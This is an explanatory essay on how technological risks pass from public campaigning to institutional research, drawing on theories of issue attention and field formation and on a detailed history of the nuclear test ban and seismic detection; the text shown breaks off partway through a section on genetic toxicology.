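# How a Technological Risk Moves from Public Campaigning to Institutional Research

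## What it means for a risk to move from campaigning to research

The first people to press for action on a technological danger are often outsiders, either campaigners or scientists acting on their own. If they succeed, universities and ministries start working on the danger, and after ten or twenty years there may be laboratories, a budget and an annual conference devoted to it. Two groups of scholars have studied parts of this process, mostly without much reference to each other. Sociologists of science study how new research fields form, and political scientists study how issues gain and lose a place in government.

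Campaigners want experts and officials to take a danger seriously, but they can lose control of their original complaint when this happens. Experts tend to rework a question into one that their methods can answer, which may not be the one the campaigners asked. The public may also stop watching once somebody seems to be in charge.

### The terms, with an invented case

Suppose a company sells wall-mounted batteries for storing solar power at home, and old ones leak a little gas into the cellar. A retired nurse notices that her neighbours are coughing. She and a chemist who has no university post hand out leaflets and petition parliament for a ban. This is advocacy, or campaigning, meaning an organised effort to change what the public or decision-makers believe or do about a risk.

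Public awareness of a risk includes both how many people know of it and how high they rank it among their concerns, which political scientists call its salience. After a television report, a pollster finds that 60 per cent of adults have heard of the battery gas leaks, up from 5 per cent. Only 2 per cent of those polled name the gas as a leading worry, so its salience is low even though most people know about it.

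Then a prominent professor of lung medicine signs the petition, and the ministry starts answering letters it had ignored. The nurse's claim has gained respectability, the standing that leads established experts and officials to take a claim or a person seriously. The ministry pays for a gas laboratory at a university, with eight permanent staff and a regular grant. The risk is now the subject of institutional research, which means that people in universities, laboratories or government bodies study it for a living, with lasting budgets and posts. The laboratory's staff measure how much of the gas it takes to injure the lungs of rats, but nobody there studies the nurse's question of whether homes should contain such batteries at all. This replacement of a broad worry by the part of it that existing methods can study is called narrowing.

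Institutional competence is a body's ability to assess a risk correctly and act on it. This requires a mandate, money, skilled staff, access to evidence and independence. The gas laboratory has money and staff, but if its scientists cannot enter cellars or see the manufacturer's failure records, it lacks competence, even if many professors vouch for it.

Respectability means being believed, while competence means being right and able to do something about the problem. The two are easy to confuse because people who cannot judge competence go by respectability instead. A minister who knows no toxicology, for example, asks who signed the letter. The nurse may be right about the cellars for years before anybody with power listens. Once officials trust the laboratory, it may issue a mistaken all-clear, which could do more harm than any error of the nurse's because people will act on it.

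### What happens when the public loses interest

In 1972 Anthony Downs, an American economist, described an "issue-attention cycle" in public concern about domestic problems. The cycle begins before the public has noticed the problem. Alarm and enthusiasm follow, then people realise what they would have to give up to make progress, and their interest gradually declines. As Simonpoli (2023) summarises it, interest declines because some people lose heart, some see that change would threaten their own position, and others get bored and turn to a newer issue. In the final "post-problem" stage, the problem remains in limbo, with occasional revivals of interest.

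Downs relied on impressions, but Peters and Hogwood (1985) looked for the cycle in United States government records for *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*. They coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982, mostly cases in which the government founded, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. They compared these with 79 Gallup polls in which people named the country's most important problem. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve policy areas and a decade later in four. In the remaining area, social welfare, it peaked before public concern.

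Peters and Hogwood also compared activity before and after the peak. In five areas it was on average 66 per cent higher afterwards, which fits Downs's view that a problem keeps some of its gains after the public loses interest. But that average leaves out housing, which also peaked in the 1940s and, by the same count, had 16 events before its peak decade and 13, 20 and 16 in the periods after. Peters and Hogwood also concede that a government can reorganise its offices without addressing the problem.

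The nurse's laboratory will probably outlast the news coverage, but different people will be watching it. Peters and Hogwood point out that once a programme exists, it has employees who worry about their jobs and their right to set the terms of the service, and often clients whom officials must consult. In the battery case, those clients might well include the manufacturer.

### Frickel and Gross on how new fields form

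A parliament cannot make a university discipline respectable by passing a law, the way it can create an office. *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, by the American sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), is the usual starting point for explaining how a discipline gains respectability. It compares the rise of a new field to the rise of a social movement, and defines a scientific/intellectual movement as a collective effort to pursue a research programme or a project of thought against resistance from other scientists or intellectuals. Researchers need no movement if no colleague objects to their topic. Those who do meet objections have to organise, and Frickel and Gross treat all such movements as political because their members want posts, money and attention that other people now hold. Scott Frickel had earlier written a book on one such movement, genetic toxicology,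 the study of chemicals that damage genes.

The theory consists of four propositions:

1. A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status intellectuals have complaints against the main tendencies of the day. Somebody with a secure chair and a large reputation can afford to dissent.
2. It is more likely to succeed when conditions give it access to key resources, such as research funds, jobs, rare equipment or data, and prestige.
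3. Its chances improve with its access to places where members have sustained contact with possible recruits. Laboratories, conferences, research retreats and university departments all serve.
4. Its success depends on how well members frame their ideas to fit the concerns of people already in the field.

The fourth proposition affects campaigners most directly. "Poisoned cellars" is a good phrase for a leaflet, but a toxicologist deciding whether to spend five years on the subject would rather hear about an unstudied relation between dose and response. The wording that recruits researchers therefore also narrows the question, and campaigners may have to choose how much narrowing to accept in order to recruit them.

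Frickel told Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, that the common belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken. On his account, good ideas are "necessary but insufficient", and the ones that win are those whose champions build networks and alliances. If that is right, the theory's four propositions help predict which fields will become established and respected, but give almost no indication of which will be correct.

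Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a blog essay on the philosophy of social science, objects to the phrase "general theory". It describes the propositions as generalisations about conditions that help or hinder a movement, with little explanation of how particular institutions and networks produced a particular change. The criticism seems fair, especially of the second proposition, since money and jobs would probably help any movement.

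The first proposition is more open to doubt, and there is a competing account. In Astral Codex Ten's *Give Up Seventy Percent Of The Way Through The Hyperstitious Slur Cascade*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls an earlier idea of a "respectability cascade", in which more respectable people sign on to something taboo, making it less taboo and so easier for others to join. In this account, the eminent complainant joins late. The two accounts could both be true of the same risk, with the nurse starting the campaign and the professor starting the field. But a historian who dates the movement from the professor's signature will always find the first proposition confirmed, so the result depends heavily on the starting date chosen.

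### Boundary work

Resistance to a new field often takes the form of a dispute over who counts as a scientist. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn named this boundary work, which he defines in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983) as scientists publicly crediting science with selected qualities to mark off other people's activities as non-science. Being counted as a scientist matters for funding and authority. When Gieryn wrote, American universities received about $1 billion a year in tax money for basic research, and courts and legislators called scientists as experts.

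One reason scientists do this work is to extend their authority into areas that others control. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall wanted public money for science when clergymen and engineers had more prestige. He described science as empirical and useful when arguing against the clergy, and as theoretical and pure, a part of high culture like Homer, when arguing against the engineers. Gieryn does not call this choice of descriptions dishonest, since science is all of these things.

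Boundary work can also exclude rivals who already claim to be scientists. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, phrenologists judged people's characters by the bumps on their skulls, and the public took them for scientists until at least 1820. Their leading advocate, George Combe, invited audiences to test the claims by their own observation. The city's anatomists and their allies replied that only trained people could judge. Combe failed to get the university's chair of logic and could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The Royal Society of Edinburgh seldom admitted phrenology as a subject. Physiological psychologists took over some ideas of phrenology's founder, Franz Joseph Gall, but still excluded Combe.

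Combe's popularity did not give him standing among experts, which is an uncomfortable lesson for campaigners. A field can also accept a claim without admitting the people who made it. Snobbery and professional interests gave the anatomists reasons to keep phrenology out, but phrenology was also wrong. When the philosopher William Hamilton tested Combe's hypothesis that the cerebellum is larger in men than in women, he found the opposite, and Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science and not an exact one. Exclusion by experts is therefore weak evidence of whether somebody is right or wrong, and one has to examine the experts' reasons.

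Scientists also use boundary work defensively, which matters whenever people fear a technology. In 1982 American officials wanted to restrict scientific publication because they believed the Soviet military was benefiting from it. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied that basic university research contributed very little to the leak of technology to the Soviets, and blamed equipment sales and espionage. The same report presented this research as a foundation of American technological leadership. Gieryn observes that scientists who separate the production of knowledge from its use can claim credit for the benefits and avoid blame for the harms.

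Later scholars extended the idea to government. A passage reproduced by STS Infrastructures, an online resource for the social study of science, applies it to scientists who advise regulators, where people have to decide which tasks are scientific and which are political. Scientists would determine how much gas injures a lung, while politicians would decide whether a landlord may expose a tenant to that amount, though it's possible that nobody would take up that second question. This division is one way narrowing happens, even if nobody involved intends it.

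### Signs that the shift has happened

Nobody can observe respectability directly, but lasting research leaves a paper trail:

- A budget line that returns each year without a fresh campaign. Its size is a poor guide to political interest, since budgets also grow by inertia.
- Permanent posts, so that a person can make a career of studying the risk.
- A journal, whose editors then decide what good work on the subject looks like.
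- A legal mandate, meaning a law that obliges some body to study the risk or act on it.
- Routine expert testimony: committees and courts call the same specialists as a matter of course.

Some of these signs are also causes. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a field's boundaries affect who counts as an expert and who is included in political discussion, and that these effects grow as journals, funding bodies and departments harden those boundaries. They write about research on preventing harm from artificial intelligence, but their argument would also apply to battery gas.

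The signs can also mislead. An institution may change its attitude without creating a new office. Peters and Hogwood cite the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways in the United States and greatly changed its approach to the environment with no significant change in its structure. An institution can also show all five signs and still be incompetent, because the signs establish only that it has money, staff and a mandate. Access to evidence and independence are not recorded as clearly, so somebody has to check for them case by case.

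### Reversals and overlaps

A risk can also move from research back to campaigning. Governments sometimes abolish organisations because they are no longer needed, as with some defence bodies after the Second World War and the Korean War, and sometimes because a new administration has other priorities. In the second case the risk remains, and any continued pressure to address it will come from campaigners. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* treats the creation and destruction of policy institutions as parts of one process, which continues as issues rise and recede.

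Campaigning and research can also happen at the same time, sometimes in the same person's work. Frickel, Torcasso and Anderson (2015), in *The Organization of Expert Activism*, use the term "shadow mobilization" for the way experts organise inside social movements, where outsiders have trouble seeing them. The overlap may be even closer in research on AI risk. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a community whose recruiting and knowledge production reinforce each other. In such cases, "from campaigning to research" describes a change in the balance between the two activities, which never fully separate.

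### Cases with known endings

Most of what is known about how risks move from campaigning to research comes from case histories, and historians tend to choose cases because they know how they ended. Suppose that 100 campaigns each warn of a different danger, and 80 of them recruit a famous scientist. Ten of the dangers become research fields, eight of them with a famous scientist attached. Fame made no difference in this example, because the success rate is one in ten both with a famous scientist (8 of 80) and without one (2 of 20). But a historian who studies only the ten successes may well conclude that fame helped, and would have to study the failures to discover that it didn't.

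Frickel and Gross knew of the problem, so they included failed movements among their examples. This helps, but it misses failures that left no record, such as a campaign that collapsed after one leaflet. Hindsight also distorts judgements of competence. An agency that ignored a warning looks foolish if the danger proved real and sensible if it did not, though its staff may have had the same evidence in both cases.

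A single well-documented history can still show that a risk can move from campaigning to research, and what steps people took to move it. Estimating how often such attempts succeed would require a count of them. Researchers who study street protest can count strikes and marches using newspaper reports. Frickel wanted to do the same for intellectual movements, but told Muehlhauser that it was difficult to find a systematic way to identify them across disciplines and over long periods.

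## Turning a public fear into research questions: fallout, the test ban and seismology

The campaign against nuclear weapons testing is a useful case because verbatim transcripts survive of the talks between the two sides' scientists. The campaign began with a fear of radioactive dust, and less than six years later the scientists whom governments had sent to help were arguing about how many earthquakes happen worldwide each year.

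On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded the BRAVO hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, releasing as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* ranks it as the worst nuclear test in American history. Radioactive fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. According to a history in the Marshall Islands archive of ICAAD, a human rights group, the Eisenhower administration briefly considered a halt, but it wanted to keep its technical lead over the Soviet Union and could find no way to enforce a ban. Officials were therefore concerned about enforcement from the start, although the public's fear had little to do with it.

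### The Commission's report on its own tests

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which made and tested the bombs, also held the best data on fallout. In February 1955 Ralph Lapp, an outsider working from unclassified information, published estimates of the danger in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The Federation of American Scientists reported in *Fall-Out* (1955) that the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, released official figures on 15 February, soon after Lapp's article appeared.

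The official figures for BRAVO were alarming. The test had contaminated about 7,000 square miles so heavily that anybody living there might have had to flee or take shelter to survive. In *The Effects of High-Yield Nuclear Explosions*, Strauss (1955) presented this mainly as a lesson about a future war. He said the average American had received roughly as much radiation from all the tests as from one chest X-ray, and he saw no reason to believe that American testing had caused any "serious public hazard". He also conceded that opinions on genetic damage varied widely and that nobody had conclusive data. Two months later, according to the news report *Dangers from Tests* (Papers Past), he attacked "reckless and alarming" predictions.

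Critics widely dismissed the Commission's report as a biased defence of testing, according to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the technical side of the test ban talks. The X-ray comparison may well have been accurate, but some people received far more than the average dose, and if small doses do harm, a tiny dose to everybody can still kill many people. Most specialists already assumed that small doses could damage genes. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) describes how an American committee of radiation experts dropped the term "tolerance dose" in 1946 because it thought no amount of radiation was certifiably safe.

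Walker and Wellock, official historians at the agency that later regulated nuclear power, trace part of the Commission's trouble to a 1954 law that required it to continue the weapons programme, promote commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from the hazards of that power. They consider these duties incompatible within one agency. A reactor dispute in 1956 supports their view. A group of utilities wanted to build an advanced reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo, and the Commission's panel of outside experts had too little information to be confident that it could run safely there. The commissioners granted a conditional construction permit anyway, by three votes to one, and refused to show the panel's report to the governor of Michigan. While the application was still under review, Strauss had told Congress that he was going to the ground-breaking ceremony.

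Congressional staff then considered giving promotion and regulation to separate agencies but advised against it, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit qualified people. Almost everyone who understood reactors worked for employers who wanted to build them, so a more independent regulator might have had less expertise.

### Pauling and Teller

Linus Pauling, who had won the Nobel Prize in chemistry in 1954, campaigned by estimating how many deaths nuclear tests would cause. In a speech that appears in Suffolk University's *Dr. Linus Pauling, November 16, 1958* (2009), he estimated that one large test sacrificed 15,000 unborn children. He also thought each year of testing would kill about 15,000 people then living, through leukaemia, bone cancer and other diseases. The physicist Edward Teller, who had championed the hydrogen bomb, instead compared the risks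 an individual faced, arguing that smoking would shorten lives far more than fallout. He and the physicist Albert Latter wrote that a luminous watch dial could give its wearer far more radiation than fallout did, as Arms Control Wonk's *The First Debate Over Downwinders* recounts. Pauling and Teller debated on San Francisco television on 20 February 1958.

Both men could have been right on these points. In a world of almost three billion people, 15,000 deaths would be about one in 200,000, a much smaller risk than smoking. Laboratory research cannot settle whether a government should judge fallout by the number of deaths or by how each person's risk compares with other risks, or how many deaths a better warhead is worth. Teller and Latter also suggested that small doses might do no harm, which research could in principle settle. But Walker and Wellock say the controversy revealed how little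 scientists knew about low doses. It led expert committees to tighten their recommended limits, though they insisted they had no evidence that the old ones had been dangerously high.

Meanwhile, Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition signed by 9,235 scientists on 15 January 1958, according to the National Library of Medicine. Time, which put the eventual total at 11,021 signatures from 49 countries, pointed out in a hostile profile of Pauling that the petition did not mention control or inspection. President Eisenhower engaged in boundary work when he complained about scientists who seemed to be "out of their own field of competence". Diplomats could still use the signatures, and in April 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, cited the 9,235 names in a letter to the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, which is now in a digital archive at the University of Maryland.

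### From fallout to detection

By then, protest had changed how the United States tested. On 19 September 1957 it exploded a 1.7-kiloton bomb, RAINIER, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT, deep enough under Nevada that no radioactive material escaped. Gerald Johnson, who ran the test programme of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later wrote that concern about fallout had encouraged the move to underground testing, since his teams had sometimes waited three weeks for a safe wind. Underground testing largely answered the complaint about fallout. It also made a test ban easier to cheat on, because the only sign of a deep explosion that reaches another country is a tremor, and earthquakes cause tremors too.

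The other push came from foreign opinion. *Letter From John Foster Dulles to Eisenhower* (Dulles, 1958) enclosed the record of a meeting Dulles held on 26 April as secretary of state. He told his advisers that unless the United States soon showed that it favoured reducing arms, it might "lose Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom". Strauss called testing a false issue and said the danger to humanity was nuclear war. One general suggested getting an authoritative study to prove that fallout was harmless. Strauss and James Killian, the president's science adviser, replied that the American and British scientific bodies had already produced one.

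Nobody at that meeting cited deaths from fallout as a reason to stop the tests. The campaign had still influenced them, because it meant that testing was losing the United States support among its allies. Dulles also mentioned that the government had been stressing technical studies of inspection as "a practical way of making a start". A panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had just reported that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions as small as one or two kilotons.

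Two days later Eisenhower (1958), in *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, called such studies "necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. Khrushchev had objected that the two governments should first agree to stop testing, a political question that technical experts could not answer. He also suspected the talks were a way to delay a ban. He gave in on 9 May, but Richards and Zavales think each side had read Eisenhower's phrase differently. The Soviets saw the technical talks as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans saw them as a test of whether a treaty was feasible.

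Pauling had asked whether anybody should test nuclear weapons, but the experts who went to Geneva had the much narrower task of working out whether anybody could test them in secret.

### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on 1 July 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. They agreed fairly easily about tests in the air and the sea. For contained underground tests they had data from only one explosion, RAINIER, and those data were unreliable. The Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected RAINIER no more than 250 miles (about 400 kilometres) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording in Alaska. Richards and Zavales note that the same recording contains many other signals of similar size within 24 hours, so the corrected figure was also doubtful.

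The experts accepted only one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas in an earthquake the ground at some stations should first move down. To use this test, a seismologist has to distinguish that first movement from background noise, which is hard if the explosion is small or the station is far away.

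The size of the monitoring network depended on how small an explosion governments wanted to identify. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events of one kiloton and up would take about 650 stations. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land, each with about ten seismographs, which he thought would identify 90 per cent of events of five kilotons or more. The conference adopted a version of Penney's plan on 21 August and declared "a workable and effective control system" technically feasible. The remaining 10 per cent would amount to 20 suspicious events a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The experts could not agree on who would decide whether to inspect them.

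Penney's figure of five kilotons was a compromise between two delegations, and no finding in seismology could have shown that it was good enough. Richards and Zavales regard this as a lasting problem in test ban debates: governments ask technical experts what a network can detect, and the discussion shifts to whether that level of detection is acceptable, which is ultimately a political question.

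### The 1959 dispute

Diplomats began negotiating on 31 October 1958, and all three nuclear powers soon stopped testing. The United States had fired several more underground shots that October, and in January 1959 its negotiators announced that, judging by the data from those shots, Penney's network would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. The Soviets refused for months to consider the data, but in November they sent seismologists to a second round of technical talks. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth reconstructs the quarrel from the transcripts.

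Seismologists describe the strength of a tremor by its magnitude, M, a logarithmic scale on which one unit is a tenfold difference in the size of the waves. To know which bombs a network would catch, they have to convert the yield of a bomb, Y in kilotons, into a magnitude. The two delegations drew different lines through data from the same few American explosions:

- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
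- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

At one kiloton, where log Y is 0, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. At 20 kilotons, where log Y is about 1.30, they give 4.95 and 5.07. The two formulas give the same value when 3.65 + log Y = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y, so log Y is 1.65 and Y is about 45 kilotons. The table also includes two formulas that seismologists published decades later, as reported by Richards and Zavales.

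| Yield (kilotons) | US, 1959 | Soviet, 1959 | Nevada site, 1981 | Soviet site in Kazakhstan, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.92 | 4.45 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 4.67 | 4.49 | 4.97 |
| 20 | 4.95 | 5.07 | 4.97 | 5.43 |
| 45 | 5.30 | 5.30 | 5.26 | 5.69 |

The dispute hardly mattered for large bombs. At one kiloton, the gap of 0.55 of a magnitude unit mattered much more because small earthquakes are so common. As a rule of thumb, the number of earthquakes rises about tenfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a gap of 0.55 multiplies the count by 10^0.55, or roughly 3.5. The American seismologists estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were larger than a one-kiloton explosion. Dividing by 3.5 gives about 7,000, close to the 7,400 that the Soviets first proposed.

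The 1958 conference had put the figure at 10,000 earthquakes. In their final report the Soviets lowered their estimate to 3,000. Anyone looking for a hidden one-kiloton test would have had to pick it out from eight times as many earthquakes on the American estimate as on the Soviet one. By the same rule of thumb, an eightfold difference requires a gap of about 0.9 of a unit, so the two formulas cannot account for all of it.

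The lines differed largely because the delegations disagreed about which measurements to use. Yurii Riznichenko, a Soviet seismologist, excluded two Californian stations with very low readings and every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. Readings are weak at roughly those distances because a layer deep in the Earth spreads out the waves that arrive there. For the largest test, BLANCA, the Soviet average was 5.1 and the American one was 4.8. Carl Romney, the Defense Department's seismologist, replied that the Americans used all the data and did not reject valid readings because they disagreed with other ideas. The statistician John Tukey said that other statisticians would look at anybody who used Riznichenko's methods "in a very peculiar way".

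Both sides had a reasonable argument. Leaving out weak readings after seeing them can bias the result, but including readings from a zone where waves are always weak makes an explosion look smaller than it was. The later Nevada formula gives a magnitude of 3.92 at one kiloton, almost halfway between the two delegations' figures. At 20 kilotons, it is closer to the American figure. But at the Soviet Union's main test site, where the rock carries waves better, explosions were easier to detect than even the Soviet formula implied. This comparison is rough because part of the 1959 dispute was about which of several magnitude scales to use.

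The Americans also presented a theory that exploding a bomb in a huge cavity could muffle it. Latter, one of the theory's main developers, calculated that this could weaken the signal by a factor of up to 300. Fedorov, who led the Soviet delegation, demanded to know whether Latter had come to help stop the testing or to keep it from being stopped. The question was fair, since Latter openly opposed a ban, but Bethe, who supported one, also defended the theory.

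Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, although the Americans, at least, disagreed among themselves about a ban. He found no evidence in the records that the Soviets were insincere, or that the American delegation had orders to disagree. Honest people with little data and different fears can probably end up on opposite sides. The talks ended with three separate national statements, and the problem went back to the diplomats.

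### The money

While the diplomats argued, funding for American seismology rose sharply. Killian had appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to study how to improve detection. In March 1959 the panel recommended spending about $18 million a year on better instruments and research, plus $12 million in each of two years on experimental explosions. National support for pure seismology in the United States had been about $0.7 million a year.

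The Defense Department started Project Vela that September, and its seismic branch was called Vela Uniform. According to Barth, government funding for seismology rose more than thirtyfold in the early 1960s. The National Academies' *Research Support History* puts spending on seismology up to 1970 at $202 million, or about $20 million a year, much of it for building and running instruments. In figures not adjusted for inflation, the defence research agency's seismic budget fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million by 1979, then rose to $18 million in 1982.

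Before Vela, seismology was the work of a few dozen institutions that kept their records on paper and rarely shared them. Vela paid for a worldwide network of about 125 stations with standard instruments. The stations recorded earthquakes as well as bombs, and their data gave important support to the theory that the Earth's surface consists of moving plates. Governments funded this seismology, but not the broader research that Pauling had proposed in a speech in November 1958. He wanted a peace research organisation at the United Nations, with thousands of scientists, economists and historians working on how to prevent war.

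The Defense Department was also in an awkward position, because it had opposed a test ban and was now funding the research that would show whether one was enforceable. When Vela's planners proposed small nuclear explosions for seismic research, the department wanted to add experiments on the effects of weapons. The Soviets demanded safeguards, and when the two sides could not agree on them, the Americans postponed the explosions indefinitely.

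Much of what the researchers found made a ban look easier. In 1962 they discovered that the United States had overestimated the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75. The old figure of 100 a year came from extrapolating records of 1932 and 1936, and better data reduced it to about 40. Other findings made a ban look harder. GNOME, a three-kiloton explosion in New Mexican salt in December 1961, sent surprisingly strong waves as far as Japan and Sweden, but seismologists estimated its depth at 130 kilometres when it was really about 350 metres. Under the inspection rules the Soviets had proposed, it would have passed for an earthquake.

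The test based on first motion had proved very unreliable. Seismologists made the most useful discovery in the early 1960s, too late for the negotiators. They noticed that explosions produce much weaker surface waves than earthquakes do, relative to the waves each sends through the Earth's interior. James Brune and colleagues reported in 1963 on a study of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes made surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from explosions of comparable strength. Seismologists could eventually combine this difference with an earthquake's depth and location to identify events worldwide down to about magnitude 4.5.

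### Did research make a treaty possible?

Scientific work on monitoring arguably helped to limit nuclear testing. In 1958, Eisenhower would not open political talks until scientists had agreed on a monitoring system, so without the Conference of Experts there might have been no negotiations and no pause in testing, which lasted almost three years. The comprehensive treaty of 1996 also relies on a network of seismic stations that would hardly exist without Vela.

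But research had much less to do with the treaty that governments signed in 1963. The treaty banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, and included no provisions for verification. The experts had already found in 1958 that the air and the sea were easy to monitor, and Eisenhower had offered Khrushchev a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959. The changes between then and 1963 were mostly political. The Soviets broke the pause in testing in 1961, the superpowers tested heavily, and in 1962 scientists warned about radioactive iodine in milk. Then the Cuban missile crisis frightened both governments.

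The other reading is that research gave governments a reason to wait. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had demanded in 1963. If poor detection had been the obstacle, a comprehensive treaty should have followed soon. Instead, governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over three decades, about one a week, and agreed on a treaty text only in 1996. Richards had reason to think well of his field, since defence agencies funded his research for decades, but the dates of the tests and the treaty do not depend on his opinion.

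Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, argue that the real obstacle to a test ban was that several American administrations were unwilling to stop testing. They worked for a seismology consortium and an environmental group, so they were hardly neutral, but their evidence is fairly specific. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75, a limit seismologists could also have monitored easily. Van der Vink and Paine think the defence secretary's figure of 150 prevailed because it interfered least with weapons development.

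In the 1980s American officials accused the Soviets of "likely" violations. Some Soviet tests did look too big if one ignored the difference in rock between Kazakhstan and Nevada. An American test in Alaska had already shown how large such an error could be. Its yield was 80 kilotons, but the formula used for Nevada gave 300. The 1974 agreement provided for an exchange of data that would have helped correct the yield estimates, but only after ratification. The United States delayed ratifying it, partly because senators doubted the estimates.

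It would be unfair to apply this hindsight to 1959, when seismologists had very few explosions to work from and a government that suspected cheating had some reason to want more. Inspections were a separate obstacle. In the winter of 1962–63, Kennedy wanted eight to ten a year on Soviet soil and Khrushchev offered two or three. Even if they had agreed, Kennedy could not count on enough senators to support a comprehensive ban. Still, in 1960 both sides had been willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, although they disagreed about inspections and about a pause in smaller tests. They did not need to agree about yields to set a magnitude limit, because stations measure magnitude directly. American experts thought 4.75 meant about 20 kilotons. Under later formulas, it was about 10 kilotons in Nevada and only 2.5 in Kazakhstan, so the treaty would have been stricter than the Americans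 realised, especially for the Soviets.

The claim that research made a treaty possible therefore describes 1958 fairly well, but after about 1970 research is much better described as a reason to wait, as it is in part of the later dispute over acid rain. Waiting also had a drawback that nobody could have foreseen. Richards and Zavales calculate that the network proposed in 1958 would have performed about ten times better than the United States required in 1963, but governments never built it, partly because they doubted that it would be good enough.

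The Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Senate that they could support the 1963 treaty only with an extensive underground testing programme, well-maintained weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests and better monitoring. Kennedy agreed to these conditions. Fallout, which most of the protest had been about, fell greatly, and weapons development continued through underground tests.

Detection kept improving. According to Richards's *Szilard Prize Lecture*, a 2002 National Academy of Sciences study concluded that nobody could confidently hide an underground explosion larger than one or two kilotons. The comprehensive treaty has still not entered into force, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, and disputes about compliance continue. On 6 February 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a nuclear test in June 2020.

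## How a new field is admitted or kept out: genetic toxicology and molecular nanotechnology

The test ban gave a large budget to seismology, which was already a science. Other risks have no existing field to study them, so the people who worry about them have to found one. American geneticists began doing this in 1968, when they came to fear that everyday chemicals were damaging human genes. Within about eight years they had a recognised field and a place in federal law. The advocates of molecular nanotechnology, who expected tiny machines to build things atom by atom, were much less successful. The American government started a large nanotechnology programme but spent hardly any of the money on their idea.

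### From laboratory tool to public danger

In 1941 Charlotte Auerbach and John Michael Robson, studying mustard gas in Edinburgh, discovered that a chemical could cause mutations, which are lasting changes in genes. For the next 25 years geneticists mostly valued such chemicals, called mutagens, as tools for altering the genes of flies or bacteria to learn what the genes did. Frickel (2004), in *Chemical Consequences*, finds little sign of a new field forming even in the 1960s. Geneticists tended to keep in touch with others who bred the same organisms, and seldom compared results on mutation between laboratories.

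In June 1968 James Crow, who chaired a panel of geneticists at the US National Institutes of Health, published "Chemical Risk to Future Generations" in a public interest journal. He pointed out that a chemical could pass the standard tests for poisons and still be a strong mutagen in bacteria. He thought the mildest mutations might do a population the most harm, because a mutation that kills its carrier soon disappears, while one that does slight harm can pass down through many generations. If millions of people took in small amounts of a weak mutagen, the total harm could be large even though no doctor would notice it in any one patient. Crow also feared a "genetic emergency", in which a supposedly harmless chemical turned out to be a strong mutagen after many people had taken it in.

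Little of this was new to specialists, and Rachel Carson had written about mutagens in *Silent Spring*, her 1962 book on pesticides. But Crow added a list of things a government could pay for: a database of chemicals, better tests for mutagens, routine testing of old and new compounds, and monitoring of people at risk. Frickel found Crow's arguments, and often his exact words, in the articles and lectures of the people who later built the field.

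### The society and its members

The chief organiser was Alexander Hollaender, a biochemist who had set up the Biology Division at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee and run it for two decades. Oak Ridge belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission and had grown through radiation research. It needed other work because federal support for basic research fell by 10 per cent in real terms between 1968 and 1971. In September 1968 forty biologists met in Maryland and decided to form a professional society, and in 1969 they founded the Environmental Mutagen Society.

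The society had 87 members in June 1969 and 452 a year later. It soon had a newsletter, an annual meeting and a registry of chemical mutagens. By 1976 scientists in North America, Europe and Asia had founded eight more societies and four journals, and were running regular training workshops for researchers and graduate students. Frickel counted the conferences, workshops and new organisations devoted to the subject, and found fewer than two a year from 1964 to 1968, twelve in 1969, and an average of thirteen a year from then until 1976. In the journal *Mutation Research*, index entries for chemical mutagens rose from 35 in 1968 to 361 in 1972. The journal published two volumes in 1968 and three in 1972, so the number of entries per volume rose almost sevenfold.

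Most of the society's officers were mid-career geneticists with secure government posts, which fits Frickel and Gross's proposition about high-status complainants. The founders also deliberately recruited from industry, and at the end of 1969, 44 of the 276 members worked in industrial laboratories. This recruitment gave the society allies and the companies an early say in rules they would later have to obey.

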